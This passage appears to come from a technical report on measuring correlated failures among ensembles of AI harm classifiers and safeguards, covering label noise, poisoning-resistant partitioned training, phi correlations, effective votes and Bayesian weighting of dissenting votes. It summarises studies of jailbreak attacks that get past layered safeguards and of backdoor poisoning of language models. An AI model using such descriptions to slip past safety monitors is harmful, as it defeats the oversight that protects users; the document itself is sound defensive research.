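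These results may understate the harm of sharing data, because the tool damaged the data at random. When 30% of traffic-sign labels are wrong at random, about 70% of the labels for each sign are still right, and the wrong ones are spread over 42 other signs. No single mistake is common enough for the networks to learn it as a rule. In one case, four of the seven networks misread a 70 km/h sign after training on data with half the labels wrong, but each gave a different wrong answer. Chan and colleagues suggest that the system could detect such disagreement and alert the driver. Harm classifiers with two possible outputs can't spread their errors this way, because each input has only one possible wrong answer.

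Random deletion is also a weak test of what happens when training data lacks a whole kind of harm, because it leaves fewer examples in every category without emptying any. Chan and colleagues trained every network from scratch, so their experiment can't show whether a shared pretrained base makes classifiers fail together.

Real labelling errors often cluster between particular pairs of labels. In *D-semble*, Chan, Gujarati and colleagues (2025) used a statistical tool to search the original CIFAR-10 for labelling errors, and found 724 probable mix-ups between cats and dogs but only 41 between cats and trucks. Errors clustered in this way in four of the five datasets they examined. The exception was a set of chest X-rays with only two labels, and so only one pair to confuse. A measure based on label pairs also couldn't detect clustering in a harm dataset with two labels, even if all the wrong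 labels concerned a single drug.

The group then injected mislabelling that followed these patterns and compared three ways of making members differ: different architectures, different random subsets of the data, and snapshots of one network at different points in its training. Different architectures did best overall, although the other two methods did better in several tests with half the labels wrong. Resilience also depended on which networks were combined. Among the 35 possible trios of seven networks, the most and least resilient differed by up to 0.38 in balanced accuracy, which is the share of each category classified correctly, averaged across categories.

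Differences between members' outputs with 10% of the data damaged accounted for 74% of the variation (R²) in ensembles' balanced accuracy at 50% damage, while balanced accuracy at 10% damage accounted for 39%. An operator who removes whichever member disagrees most would reduce the differences that best predicted resilience here.

UBC's *Building Robust ML Systems against Training Data Faults* also lists a 2022 comparison of five techniques for handling faulty data. According to the group's later papers, ensembles were the most resilient overall.

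### Giving more weight to members that rely on different features

Two members that rely on the same features tend to be wrong together, so their agreement should count for less. Chan, Gujarati and colleagues proposed a voting scheme based on this idea in *Harnessing Explainability to Improve ML Ensemble Resilience* (2024). They trained three networks on traffic-sign data with 30% of the labels wrong. Two of them, ConvNet and DeconvNet, mistook a slippery-road sign for a dangerous left curve and outvoted VGG11, which was right.

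The group used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each pixel contributed to a network's classification, to make a map for each network. The R² between the maps of the two mistaken networks was 0.72. The R² values between VGG11's map and those two maps were lower, at 0.53 and 0.36. The group proposed giving less weight to members whose maps resemble those of the others, but had not yet tested whether this improved the votes.

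Giving more weight to networks with more distinctive features would not by itself have reversed this vote. If each network's weight is 1 divided by its average R² with the other two, ConvNet gets 1.60, DeconvNet 1.85 and VGG11 2.25. ConvNet and DeconvNet, which were both wrong, still outvote VGG11 by 3.45 to 2.25, unless votes are also weighted by confidence and VGG11 is more than 1.5 times as confident as they are.

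The full version, by Chan, Gujarati and colleagues (2025), in *ReMlX*, does count confidence. The weight of member i is

ωᵢ = cᵢ · δᵢ · tanh(20σᵢ)

where c is the member's confidence, δ is how much its map differs on average from the others' maps, and σ is the share of its map that is close to zero. The tanh function rises quickly from 0 and levels off near 1, so the last factor mainly penalises a network whose map covers almost the whole image, which tends to go with wrong answers.

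In one example, only VGG11 recognised a "no vehicles" sign, which ConvNet and DeconvNet took for a 100 km/h limit. VGG11 relied on the thick outline of the circle, while the other two relied on its blank interior. But VGG11 was also the least accurate overall, at 72% compared with 85% and 82% for the other two. Weighting the members by accuracy would have strengthened the wrong majority, and discarding the least accurate member would have removed the only correct vote.

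Cases where only one network was right became more common as the training data got worse. In the best trio found for mislabelled traffic signs, after training on clean data, exactly one network was right on 3% of test images and exactly two were right on 15%. After training with 30% of the labels wrong, these figures rose to 12% and 24%. So among the images that some but not all of the networks got right, the share with only one correct network rose from a sixth to a third.

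By the group's measure, ReMlX was 24% more resilient than simple majority voting and 28% more resilient than the best single network, so simple majority voting improved only slightly on the best single network. ReMlX was also 12% more resilient than stacking, in which another model learns to combine the members' outputs, but its runtime overhead was about 4.5 times that of simple majority voting.

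It is uncertain how well this would work for harm classifiers. Chan and colleagues tested it only on images. They note that text would need a different way of comparing the maps, and that the maps don't always reflect what a network relied on. The lead over stacking was smaller on the chest X-rays, the only dataset with two labels. ReMlX also calculates weights only when members disagree, so if shared labels lead every member to the same wrong verdict, it outputs that verdict.

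### Training each member on a separate part of the data

Attackers can exploit shared data by poisoning it, that is, by inserting examples that teach a classifier to make a particular mistake. If all members train on the same data, a poisoned example can affect every one of them. Levine and Feizi's method, deep partition aggregation, limits each example to one member:

1. A hash function, a fixed calculation on the example itself, assigns each training example to one of k parts. Adding or removing other examples doesn't change the assignment.
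2. The developer trains one member on each part.
3. The members vote, and the label with the most votes wins.

Suppose five such members vote four to one that a prompt is harmful. One poisoned example could have affected only one part of the data, so it could have changed at most one vote. Without it, the vote would still have been at least three to two for harmful. Two poisoned examples in different parts could have changed the result.

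Each changed vote takes one from the winning side and adds one to the other, so the margin shrinks by two. If the margin is m, r insertions or deletions cannot change the result as long as m is greater than 2r.

| Vote among five members | Margin | Insertions or deletions that cannot change the result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 to 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 to 2 | 1 | 0 |

Levine and Feizi prove the general form, which is half the margin, rounded down, with an adjustment for ties. Even a unanimous vote of k members can therefore withstand at most k/2 changes. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it removes one example and inserts another, possibly into a different part. The guarantee is only that the result stays the same, even if it is wrong.

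According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the bound also covers backdoors, which combine poisoned data with a trigger in the input, if the trigger doesn't work without the poisoned data. The bound doesn't apply to members 1 to 4 of the running example, because they share their data. In the worst case, one poisoned example could change all four votes and turn a unanimous verdict into a four-to-one vote for the opposite verdict.

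The method's main drawback is lower accuracy, because each member learns from only a fraction of the data. The last column below gives the number of insertions or deletions at which half the test images are still classified correctly and provably keep that classification.

| Dataset | Members | Accuracy of one member | Accuracy of the ensemble | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
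| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.20% | 44.52% | none given |

On CIFAR-10, increasing the ensemble from 50 members to 250 lowered both accuracy and robustness, because the weaker members agreed less often and the margins shrank. For a rough comparison, the best single network in the 2021 experiments reached 92.77% accuracy after training on all of CIFAR-10, though it had a different architecture.

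A variant of the method recovers most of the accuracy by giving all members the same features, learned without labels from the complete set of images, and dividing only the labels among them. With 50 members, this reached 90.89% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the predictions for half the test images withstood 25 changed labels. But the bound then covers only changed labels. A fault in the images could affect every member through the shared features, much as a fault in a common pretrained base could.

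Later work has improved the bound and extended it to language models. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtains stronger guarantees by reusing each example in several members according to a fixed plan. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture holds and the members learn as efficiently as possible from little data, both methods come within a constant factor of the best possible defence. However, *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) points out that such ensembles may need thousands of models and thousands of times more data than a single classifier.

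*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) applies the same kind of voting to text generation, with members trained on separate parts of the fine-tuning or preference data. In practical backdoor tests, voting cut the attackers' success rate from 40–48% to below 6%. Running all the members is slow, and fine-tuning only part of each model makes this faster but weakens the robustness guarantee.

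The bound is a number of individual examples, so it offers little protection against an error repeated throughout the dataset. If labellers have marked 1,000 requests for fentanyl as harmless, the hash function sends about 200 of them to each of five parts, and all five members can learn the same mistake. Member 5 of the running example is more independent than members trained on parts of one dataset, because its data comes from elsewhere.

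### Recording each member's lineage

An operator can trace these shared faults by keeping a record of where each member came from. For the invented ensemble, it might look like this:

| Field | Members 1 to 4 | Member 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of prompts | Set A, from user reports | Set B, written by an outside testing firm |
| Source of labels | Teacher model T, following guide A | Hired reviewers, following guide B |
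| Teacher model | T | None |
| Pretrained base | Four different models | A fifth model |
| Fine-tuning | All of set A, four different seeds | All of set B, another seed |

Members 1 to 4 form one lineage because they share their prompts and the source of their labels. All five members have different base models, so comparing base models alone would miss this. In a real ensemble, lineages can overlap, since one member may share prompts with a second and a base model with a third. The operator should therefore compare the members field by field.

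Two datasets with different names may include the same public collection. An operator with access to both can check by hashing the prompts and counting matches, but this will miss lightly reworded copies. Classifiers may also share data indirectly, through a teacher model trained on another classifier's dataset. A second classifier built from the written rules behind Anthropic's biology classifier would share any gap in those rules. If a vendor doesn't disclose any of the datasets, teacher models or rules it used, it is safer to record that item as "unknown, possibly shared".

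The same record should cover the known-answer test. If teacher T labelled the test prompts, the answer key will include the teacher's mistakes. Members 1 to 4 will then gain marks for repeating those mistakes, while member 5 will lose marks for answering correctly. The record shows only which errors the members could share, so the operator has to measure how often they share them.

### Why a shared fault appears as agreement

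Of a million inputs in the running example, 10,000 are harmful, and the common cause affects 500 of those. Members 1 to 4 label all 500 harmless. If these four were the whole ensemble, their votes would be unanimous, and no one could tell the 500 inputs from harmless ones by reading the logs.

Member 5 flags 450 of the 500 and misses the other 50. Those 450 lone flags are the only votes that point to the fault, and a majority rule overrides all of them. If the operator added two more members trained on set A, and the common cause affected them too, the vote on each of these inputs would go from 4–1 to 6–1. The ensemble would seem more certain but have no new evidence about those inputs.

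## Measuring how often the members fail together

The operator measures how often the five members of the hypothetical ensemble fail together by running them all on a test with known answers and counting the inputs that two or more get wrong.

### Building the test and recording the errors

Only 1% of inputs in the example are harmful, so people would have to label about 190,000 inputs from ordinary traffic to find 1,900 harmful ones. Taking them from inputs the ensemble has already flagged would require much less labeling, but it would ruin the measurement. Under a 3-of-5 rule, the ensemble flags an input only if at least three members flag it, so the test would contain none of the harmful inputs that most members miss.

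Public benchmarks can also understate how often the members fail together, because several members may have trained on the same prompts and will then all get them right. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, the guard model Qwen3Guard-8B classified 85.3% of the full test set correctly, but only 33.8% of the new prompts that didn't come from public datasets.

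Each member judges every test input at the threshold it uses in production, and the operator records a 1 for an error and a 0 for a correct verdict. Storing the model version with each verdict helps the operator detect when a provider has switched versions. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured joint failures among automatic checks that decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action, such as deleting a database. Four of the checks were language models acting as judges. In 50 of 112 batches for one of these models, the provider ran a different version from the one Yang had requested, and in most of those 50 batches only the stored version name revealed the switch.

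The operator also has to decide in advance how to count a verdict that is neither "harmful" nor "harmless". Yang's judges could refer an action to a person, and one judge did so on 47 of the 560 actions it should have blocked. Five of the study's conclusions reversed depending on whether these referrals counted as catches or misses.

Wrong labels in the answer key can make correct answers look like joint errors. Suppose that 1% of the 1,900 "harmful" test inputs are really harmless. Two good members will both correctly pass about 18 of these 19 inputs, and the test will record 18 joint misses. That is nearly as many as two independent members with 10% miss rates would produce on the whole test. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, found such cases in a multiple-choice test taken by 37 language models. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same "wrong" answer,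 and in six of the seven the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Such cases were rare, since all 37 models failed 160 questions and Bradley considers most of the test's labels correct. Even so, a person should recheck the inputs that every member gets wrong, along with a random sample of the rest, because the members may also agree with some wrong labels.

### From joint misses to a correlation

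With the invented error rates, members 1 and 2 would on average produce these results on 1,900 harmful inputs:

| | Member 2 misses | Member 2 catches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 misses | 100 | 90 | 190 |
| Member 1 catches | 90 | 1,620 | 1,710 |
| Total | 190 | 1,710 | 1,900 |

Each member misses 10% of the 1,900 inputs, and both miss the same 100, or 5.26% of the total. If they erred independently, they would both miss 10% of 10%, or 19 inputs. The common cause accounts for 95 of the 100 shared misses, and the other 5 are coincidences.

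The correlation φ (phi) expresses this overlap as one number. It is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to the two columns of ones and zeros. If the members miss harmful inputs at rates p₁ and p₂, then

φ = (P(both miss) − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The numerator is the excess of the joint miss rate over what independence predicts, and the denominator is the product of the two standard deviations. Rearranging gives the joint miss rate:

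P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Members 1 and 2 miss 5.26% of harmful inputs together, so 0.0526 = 0.01 + 0.09φ and φ = 0.47. Members 1 and 5 miss 1% together, so φ = 0. The formula is an identity, so it holds whatever causes the overlap.

Two of the judges in Yang's data are a close real counterpart to members 1 and 2. Each missed 10.5% of the actions it should have blocked. If their failures were independent, both would have missed the same action in 1.1% of cases, but both missed it in 5.2% (29 of 560), which gives a φ of about 0.43. The counterpart to member 5 was a set of 174 text patterns that involves no language model. It missed 13.4% of the actions, and it and one of the judges both missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected under independence. But the pattern set's developers had tuned it on part of the test data. On a separate collection it missed 52.9%, and its failures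 were less independent of the judges'. The study also didn't include anyone trying to evade the checks.

φ can be low even when a much weaker member misses everything the stronger one misses. Suppose one member misses 5% of harmful inputs and another misses 20%, including all of the first member's 5%. The weaker member then catches nothing that the stronger one misses, yet φ is only 0.46. For p₁ ≤ p₂, the highest possible φ is √(p₁(1 − p₂)/(p₂(1 − p₁))), so it makes sense to report φ together with this maximum, as Yang does, or to report the joint miss rate instead.

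The operator needs to calculate φ separately for harmful and harmless inputs, because a pooled φ depends on the mix of the two. If the operator pooled all errors on ordinary traffic, φ for members 1 and 2 would be 0.02, because independent false alarms would far outnumber the few shared misses. On a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless inputs, the pooled φ for the same members would be 0.41.

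The measured φ also depends on the mix of harms in the test. If the people who wrote the test overlooked the kind of harm missing from the members' training data, members 1 and 2 would each miss 5.26% of the test inputs, independently of each other, and φ would be 0. If the test contained twice as much of that harm as real traffic does, φ would be 0.64.

When an ensemble blocks every prompt that any member flags, overlap between the members' false alarms can help, because the ensemble then blocks fewer harmless prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran their seven safeguards one at a time on 100 harmless prompts. Sixty prompts went unanswered under at least one safeguard, compared with 81 if the refusals had been independent. With all seven running together, however, 83 went unanswered, because some of these safeguards alter the prompt or the model's instructions and so affect the others. Classifiers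 that only read the input don't affect one another in this way.

### The effective number of votes

A common way to summarise correlation in a larger group is the effective number of votes. For n members with an average pairwise correlation of φ, it is

n / (1 + (n − 1)φ)

The effective number equals n when φ = 0 and 1 when φ = 1. For members 1 to 4, it is 4 / (1 + 3 × 0.47), or about 1.65.

The formula comes from survey statistics and describes the variance of an average. If n quantities each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation φ, their average has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)φ)/n. The average of a notional 1.65 independent quantities would have the same variance.

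The effective number helps in deciding whether another member is worth adding. Another member from the first lineage would raise it from 1.65 to 1.73, whereas Member 5, which has no correlation with the others, raises it to 2.34. With members from the first lineage alone, the effective number could not exceed 1/φ, or 2.11, however many were added.

Studies of language models that grade text report similarly low figures. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another. The average φ was 0.39 and the effective number of votes was 2.18, with a 95% interval of 2.07 to 2.31. The last four judges together added only 0.22 of a vote. *SynthAVE* (2026) found that 21 judge configurations amounted to about 2.6 effective votes, with an average correlation between judges of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across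 families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports 3.51 effective votes for a group of ten, and found that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. These figures show what is common among language models, but none of the judges was a safety classifier, so operators can't use them in place of measuring their own ensemble.

The effective number of votes doesn't give the error rate of a vote. If members 1 to 4 were equivalent to 1.65 independent members with 10% miss rates, they would all miss a harmful input with probability 0.1 to the power of 1.65, or 2.2%. In the example, all four fail together on 5.0% of harmful inputs.

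### Why figures for pairs are not enough

The 5.0% cannot be calculated from φ alone, because groups with identical pairwise figures can behave quite differently. Suppose there is no common cause, but harmful inputs vary in difficulty. Each input has its own probability of being missed, which is the same for all four members, and given that probability, the members err independently. If the probabilities follow a beta distribution, one of a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1, the number of members that miss an input follows a beta-binomial distribution.

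With beta parameters of 1/9 and 1, the chance that k given members all miss is 1/(1 + 9k). Each member misses 1/10 of harmful inputs and any two members both miss 1/19, or 5.26%, so the miss rates and φ match the running example. But all four members miss only 1/37, or 2.7%. The table shows how many of 10,000 harmful inputs each number of members would miss.

| Members 1 to 4 that miss the input | Independent errors | Common cause | Beta-binomial |
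|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,561 | 7,652 | 8,000 |
| One | 2,916 | 1,701 | 889 |
| Two | 486 | 142 | 494 |
| Three | 36 | 5 | 347 |
| Four | 1 | 500 | 270 |

If the four voted alone and one flag were enough to block an input, 500 harmful inputs would get through in the common-cause case, compared with 270 in the beta-binomial case. If blocking took two flags, more would get through in the beta-binomial case, about 617 compared with 505. An operator who knew only the miss rates and φ couldn't tell which of the two ensembles they had.

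Pairwise figures limit how often a majority vote can be wrong. *How many classifiers do we need?* (Kim, Hodgkinson and colleagues, 2024) reviews several such limits, which use the members' average error rate and the average rate at which two members are wrong together. For members 1 to 4, one of these limits guarantees only that a majority misses no more than about 25% of harmful inputs. To get tighter limits, the paper adds a quantity called polarization, which depends on how errors are spread across inputs and how often more than half the members are wrong. The two ensembles in the table have the same φ but different polarization.

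It is simpler to count how many inputs three, four or all five members missed, using the same records of ones and zeros that give φ. Kohli found that all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

Yang proposes summarizing the joint miss rate as the number of independent members that would produce it. When each member misses a share p, this number is ln P(all miss) / ln p. It is 1.30 for members 1 to 4 with the common cause and 1.57 in the beta-binomial case, so it distinguishes two ensembles that both have 1.65 effective votes. In Yang's data, any two judges were equivalent to 1.2 to 1.6 independent members, and the text patterns plus one judge were equivalent to 1.8 to 2.1.

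Counting shared failures also shows what a member adds to the ensemble, which its own accuracy doesn't. Yang extended the text patterns with rules for cloud services, which lowered their miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting referrals as misses. But the extension caught nothing that a group of three judges had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 85.7% of the actions on its own, yet for each group of three judges, it caught two or three actions that the group had missed.

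### How many harmful inputs the test needs

The number of harmful inputs in the test limits how precisely the operator can measure a joint miss rate. With N harmful inputs and a joint miss rate of P, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96√(P(1 − P)/N). For P = 5% and a margin of one percentage point, N has to be about 1,800. Halving the margin requires four times as many inputs, about 7,300.

In a test with 100 harmful inputs, members 1 and 2 would both miss about five, giving an interval of roughly 1% to 9% for their joint miss rate. That barely separates the pair from two independent members, which would both miss 1% of the inputs. With Yang's 560 actions, the interval for the two judges' joint miss rate is about 3.6% to 7.3%, which rules out the predicted 1.1% but leaves the size of the overlap uncertain.

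These figures assume that the inputs are unrelated to one another. If a tester writes 100 harmful requests and rewords each to make 18 versions, the resulting 1,800 inputs provide much less information than 1,800 unrelated ones would. The formula for effective votes applies here too. If errors on two versions of the same request have a correlation of 0.5, the 1,800 inputs provide as much information as 1,800 / (1 + 17 × 0.5), or about 190, unrelated inputs.

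A small test that finds no joint misses proves little. If none of 300 harmful inputs gets past both members of a pair, the true joint miss rate could still be as high as 1%. The problem is worse for larger groups. In the example, all five members miss the same 0.5% of harmful inputs, 500 times as often as independence predicts, but a test with 100 harmful inputs would contain no such case about 61% of the time.

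Butler and Finelli describe the same problem in redundant software. Suppose each version of a program fails once in 10,000 hours, and joint failures occur once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would most likely show no joint failures, and an engineer who concluded that the versions fail independently would calculate a failure rate hundreds of times too low. A classifier that misses 10% of harmful inputs fails much more often than aircraft software, so an operator can measure joint failures directly.

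### Shared wrong answers among hundreds of language models

An operator choosing members may want some idea of how much their errors overlap before testing them. The largest comparison so far, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), used language models' published answers to multiple-choice questions on two leaderboards. For each pair of models, it counted how often they chose the same wrong option on the questions both had answered wrongly.

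| | Helm | HuggingFace |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer, average over pairs | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Same wrong answer if chosen at random | 0.33 | 0.13 |

The random rate is lower on HuggingFace because most of its questions have ten options, while those on Helm have four. Every pair on HuggingFace and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than chance would predict.

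The group then used regression to see which pairs agreed most. Agreement was 0.07 higher on HuggingFace and 0.02 higher on Helm when both models came from the same developer. It was 0.08 higher for models with the same base architecture on HuggingFace, where that information was available. Accurate models agreed more on their errors even with these factors held constant. On Helm, agreement was about 0.14 higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. An operator who replaces weak members with stronger ones from different companies may therefore gain less diversity than expected.

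Some overlaps had no apparent explanation. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. A lineage record based on developers' disclosures would have listed the two models as unrelated.

Kim, Garg and colleagues' measure doesn't carry over to harm classifiers. With only two possible labels, members that both err always agree, so every pair would score 100%. Harm classifiers need a measure of how often both members err, which the paper's main figures leave out. Their measure also treats all wrong options alike, so some of the agreement may come from good models choosing the same nearly right option. The findings about developers and accuracy are reasons to suspect that two classifiers' errors overlap, but they don't show how much.

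### Seven safeguards, and the part that difficulty plays

Alotaibi and Ahmed's study is closer to the operator's problem because it measured safeguards around a language model, on 100 harmful requests. They point out that "fail together" can mean three things when someone is actively trying to get past the safeguards:

- Same request: an attacker prepares a separate prompt against each safeguard, and the same harmful requests get past both.
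- Same prompt: both safeguards receive an identical prompt and both let it through.
- Whole system: an attacker works against all the safeguards at once and gets past them.

The formula for P(both miss) applies only to the second case. Results for one case don't carry over to another, because a prompt written to get past one safeguard may be easy for the other to catch.

For the first case, φ ranged from 0.49 to 0.65 among the 15 pairs that didn't include the guard model, an 8-billion-parameter safety classifier. This overlap could not be distinguished from the overlap between repeated attacks on the model with no safeguards. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack several times against that unprotected model. The attack involves chance, so its results varied from run to run, but any two runs tended to succeed on the same requests, with an average φ of 0.62. No pair of safeguards exceeded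 this baseline by more than 0.03, while the baseline varied by 0.09 between runs and the typical 95% interval for a pair was 0.34 wide.

The safeguards did not fail independently, since a φ near 0.62 is far from 0, but the overlap may have little to do with the safeguards themselves. Some requests are easier to get the model to answer than others, and that alone makes any two safeguards appear to fail together. When Alotaibi and Ahmed controlled for how often each request succeeded without safeguards, the average φ fell from 0.59 to 0.17, a drop of 71%. In a second method, which estimates the φ that difficulty alone would produce, difficulty accounted for 83% of the overlap.

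In the second case (identical prompts), φ was 1.00 for one pair because neither safeguard blocked any of the 800 prompts. Each also had a φ of 1.00 when compared with using no safeguard. In the first case, the guard model's correlations with everything else were low, from 0.01 to 0.11, mainly because it had so few failures to correlate. φ therefore needs to be reported alongside the individual miss rates.

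In the third case, six safeguards without the guard model let 57% of the requests through, compared with 47% predicted from attacks on each safeguard separately. The guard model let through 3% under one method of attack and 19% under another that made far fewer attempts. A joint miss rate measured on ordinary harmful prompts can therefore be lower than the rate under deliberate attack.

One limit of the study is that the models behind its safeguards, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat, date from 2023 and are small by current standards. On Llama-2, difficulty explained only 34% of the association, and the baseline was too unstable for a useful comparison. Only the two probes shared training data. They had the highest φ of any pair, at 0.65, but their lead was within the noise, so the study can't show how much shared training data adds to the association.

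Other estimates of how much difficulty contributes also vary widely. Yang estimates that it accounts for 32% to 62% of the correlation between judges, depending on how difficulty is measured and whether referrals count as misses. Kohli measured difficulty by disagreement among 100 human annotators and found that it explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved, or 14% with finer categories. These percentages don't all describe the same quantity, and each depends on a proxy for difficulty, which nobody can observe directly.

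The cause of the overlap matters when the operator considers replacing a member. If an input is hard for any classifier, a new member trained on different data will probably miss it too, but if the members miss it because of a gap in set A, such a member can fill that gap. The cause doesn't affect predictions of how many harmful inputs get through today, because the joint miss rate is the same either way.

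Comparing members across lineages helps to separate the effect of shared lineage from that of input difficulty. Member 5 catches most of the inputs that the common cause covers, so those inputs can't be hard for every classifier, even though they look extremely difficult from the verdicts of members 1 to 4 alone. If the members of a real ensemble had similar miss rates, with a φ of 0.47 within a lineage and 0.20 between lineages because of difficulty, the difference of 0.27 would be a rough estimate of what the shared lineage adds.

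## What one member's disagreement tells you about an input

In the hypothetical ensemble, members 1 to 4 label a prompt harmless and member 5 flags it. Disagreement alone is no cause for alarm, because the five members disagree on about a tenth of inputs even when none is broken. To judge a particular disagreement, the operator needs to know how much more often harmful prompts produce that pattern of votes than harmless prompts.

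### From votes to a probability of harm

Bayes' rule combines the votes with the share of inputs that are harmful. In terms of odds, it is

odds of harm after the votes = odds before the votes × P(votes | harmful) / P(votes | harmless)

The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. If it is above 1, the votes are evidence for harm, and if it is below 1, they are evidence against harm. Since 1% of inputs are harmful, the odds of harm before the votes are 1 to 99.

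If all five members erred independently, their probabilities would simply multiply:

- For a harmful prompt, four members miss and one catches: 0.1⁴ × 0.9 = 0.00009.
- For a harmless prompt, four members are right and one raises a false alarm: 0.98⁴ × 0.02 = 0.01845.

The likelihood ratio is 0.00009 / 0.01845, or 1/205, so these votes are 205 times as likely for a harmless input as for a harmful one. The odds of harm fall to about 1 to 20,300, a probability of 0.005%.

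The common cause changes only the figure for harmful prompts. Members 1 to 4 all miss the 5% that it covers, and very occasionally they all miss one of the others:

- P(members 1 to 4 all miss) = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0526⁴ = 0.05001.
- P(votes | harmful) = 0.05001 × 0.9 = 0.04501.

The likelihood ratio is now 0.04501 / 0.01845, or 2.44, so the same votes are now evidence of harm. The odds of harm rise to 2.44 to 99, a probability of 2.4%. The prompt is still probably harmless, but it is nearly 500 times as likely to be harmful as in the first calculation.

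Engineers who combine signals from several sensors call the first method the Chair–Varshney rule. It adds the logarithms of the individual likelihood ratios. According to *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (2026), the rule is optimal when the sensors' decisions are independent given the true state and their error rates are known. *Fusion of Correlated Decisions Using Regular Vine Copulas* (2018) notes that the optimal rules for correlated decisions also need information about how the decisions or observations vary together. Here, that information is the 5% of harmful inputs that members 1 to 4 all miss.

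### Why the fourth harmless vote adds nothing

Member 5's flag alone is 45-to-1 evidence of harm (0.9 / 0.02). The table shows how strongly the first lineage's votes of "harmless" count against that flag.

| Harmless votes from members 1 to 4 | Against harm, if errors are independent | Against harm, with the common cause |
|---|---|---|
| One | 9.8 to 1 | 9.8 to 1 |
| Two | 96 to 1 | 18.2 to 1 |
| Three | 941 to 1 | 18.8 to 1 |
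| Four | 9,224 to 1 | 18.4 to 1 |

If the members' errors have a common cause, a fourth harmless vote slightly weakens the evidence that the prompt is harmless. When three members have missed a harmful prompt, the common cause is almost always the reason, so the fourth is nearly certain to miss it too, whereas on a harmless prompt the fourth member votes harmless only 98% of the time.

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) found the same effect in police line-ups. The paper assumed that witnesses pick out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time, but that in a badly run line-up they pick the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is badly run, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

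According to Li and Hai's *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), near-unanimous approval can be a sign of a shared error when members' errors are more strongly correlated on bad cases than on good ones. The invented ensemble meets this condition because members 1 to 4 share misses but not false alarms.

### When blocking pays

A 2.4% probability of harm can be enough to justify blocking a prompt, because the choice depends on the expected cost of each decision. Elkan (2001) points out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that it can be rational to refuse a large credit card payment even if it is most likely legitimate.

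Let P be the probability of harm, M the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Letting the prompt through costs P × M on average, and blocking it costs (1 − P) × F. Blocking is cheaper when

M / F > (1 − P) / P

The right-hand side is the odds against harm. With the common cause, those odds are about 41 to 1, so blocking is worthwhile if a miss is more than 41 times as bad as a false alarm. If errors were independent, a miss would have to be more than about 20,300 times as bad.

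Counting inputs gives the same answer. Out of a million inputs, 450 harmful and 18,263 harmless ones produce this pattern, so blocking them all causes about 41 false alarms for each miss it prevents. An operator who considers a miss as bad as 1,000 false alarms but assumes the members are independent would ignore member 5 and let all 450 harmful inputs through.

Few operators can say how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm, but that ratio follows from the lowest probability of harm at which they would block. In an example from *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20% considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Alternatively, an operator can limit the false-alarm rate and catch as much harm as possible within that limit, which is called the Neyman–Pearson approach. *A Game-Theoretic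 Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) recommends it when the prior probabilities are unknown or it is unclear how bad each kind of error is. Blocking every lone flag from member 5 would use up 1.8 percentage points of such a limit.

A slower check can lower the threshold for acting on these prompts. If the effort of a reliable human review is a tenth as bad as a false alarm, reviewing them is worthwhile once a miss is more than about four times as bad as a false alarm.

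The probability also depends on how common harmful inputs are where the ensemble runs. On a test set in which half the inputs are harmful, 71% of the inputs flagged only by member 5 would be harmful, compared with 2.4% in ordinary traffic. Elkan gives a formula for correcting such figures, which amounts to replacing the test set's prior odds of harm with those of ordinary traffic.

### When the dissenter shares data with the majority

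Now suppose member 1 flags a prompt as harmful while members 2 to 5 label it harmless. The vote is still four to one, and if the members' errors were independent, it would still favor "harmless" by 205 to 1.

With the common cause, member 1's flag means that the common cause doesn't cover the prompt, because otherwise member 1 would have missed it too. If the prompt is harmful, members 2 to 4 must each have missed it separately, with probability 5.26%, and member 5 must have missed it as well:

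- P(votes | harmful) = 0.95 × 0.9474 × 0.0526³ × 0.1 = 0.0000131.
- P(votes | harmless) = 0.02 × 0.98⁴ = 0.01845.

Together, the votes favor "harmless" over "harmful" by about 1,400 to 1. Member 1's dissent should therefore get even less weight than it would in an ensemble with independent errors. The other members of its lineage have no shared blind spot on this prompt that could explain their votes, and the one member from another lineage agrees with them.

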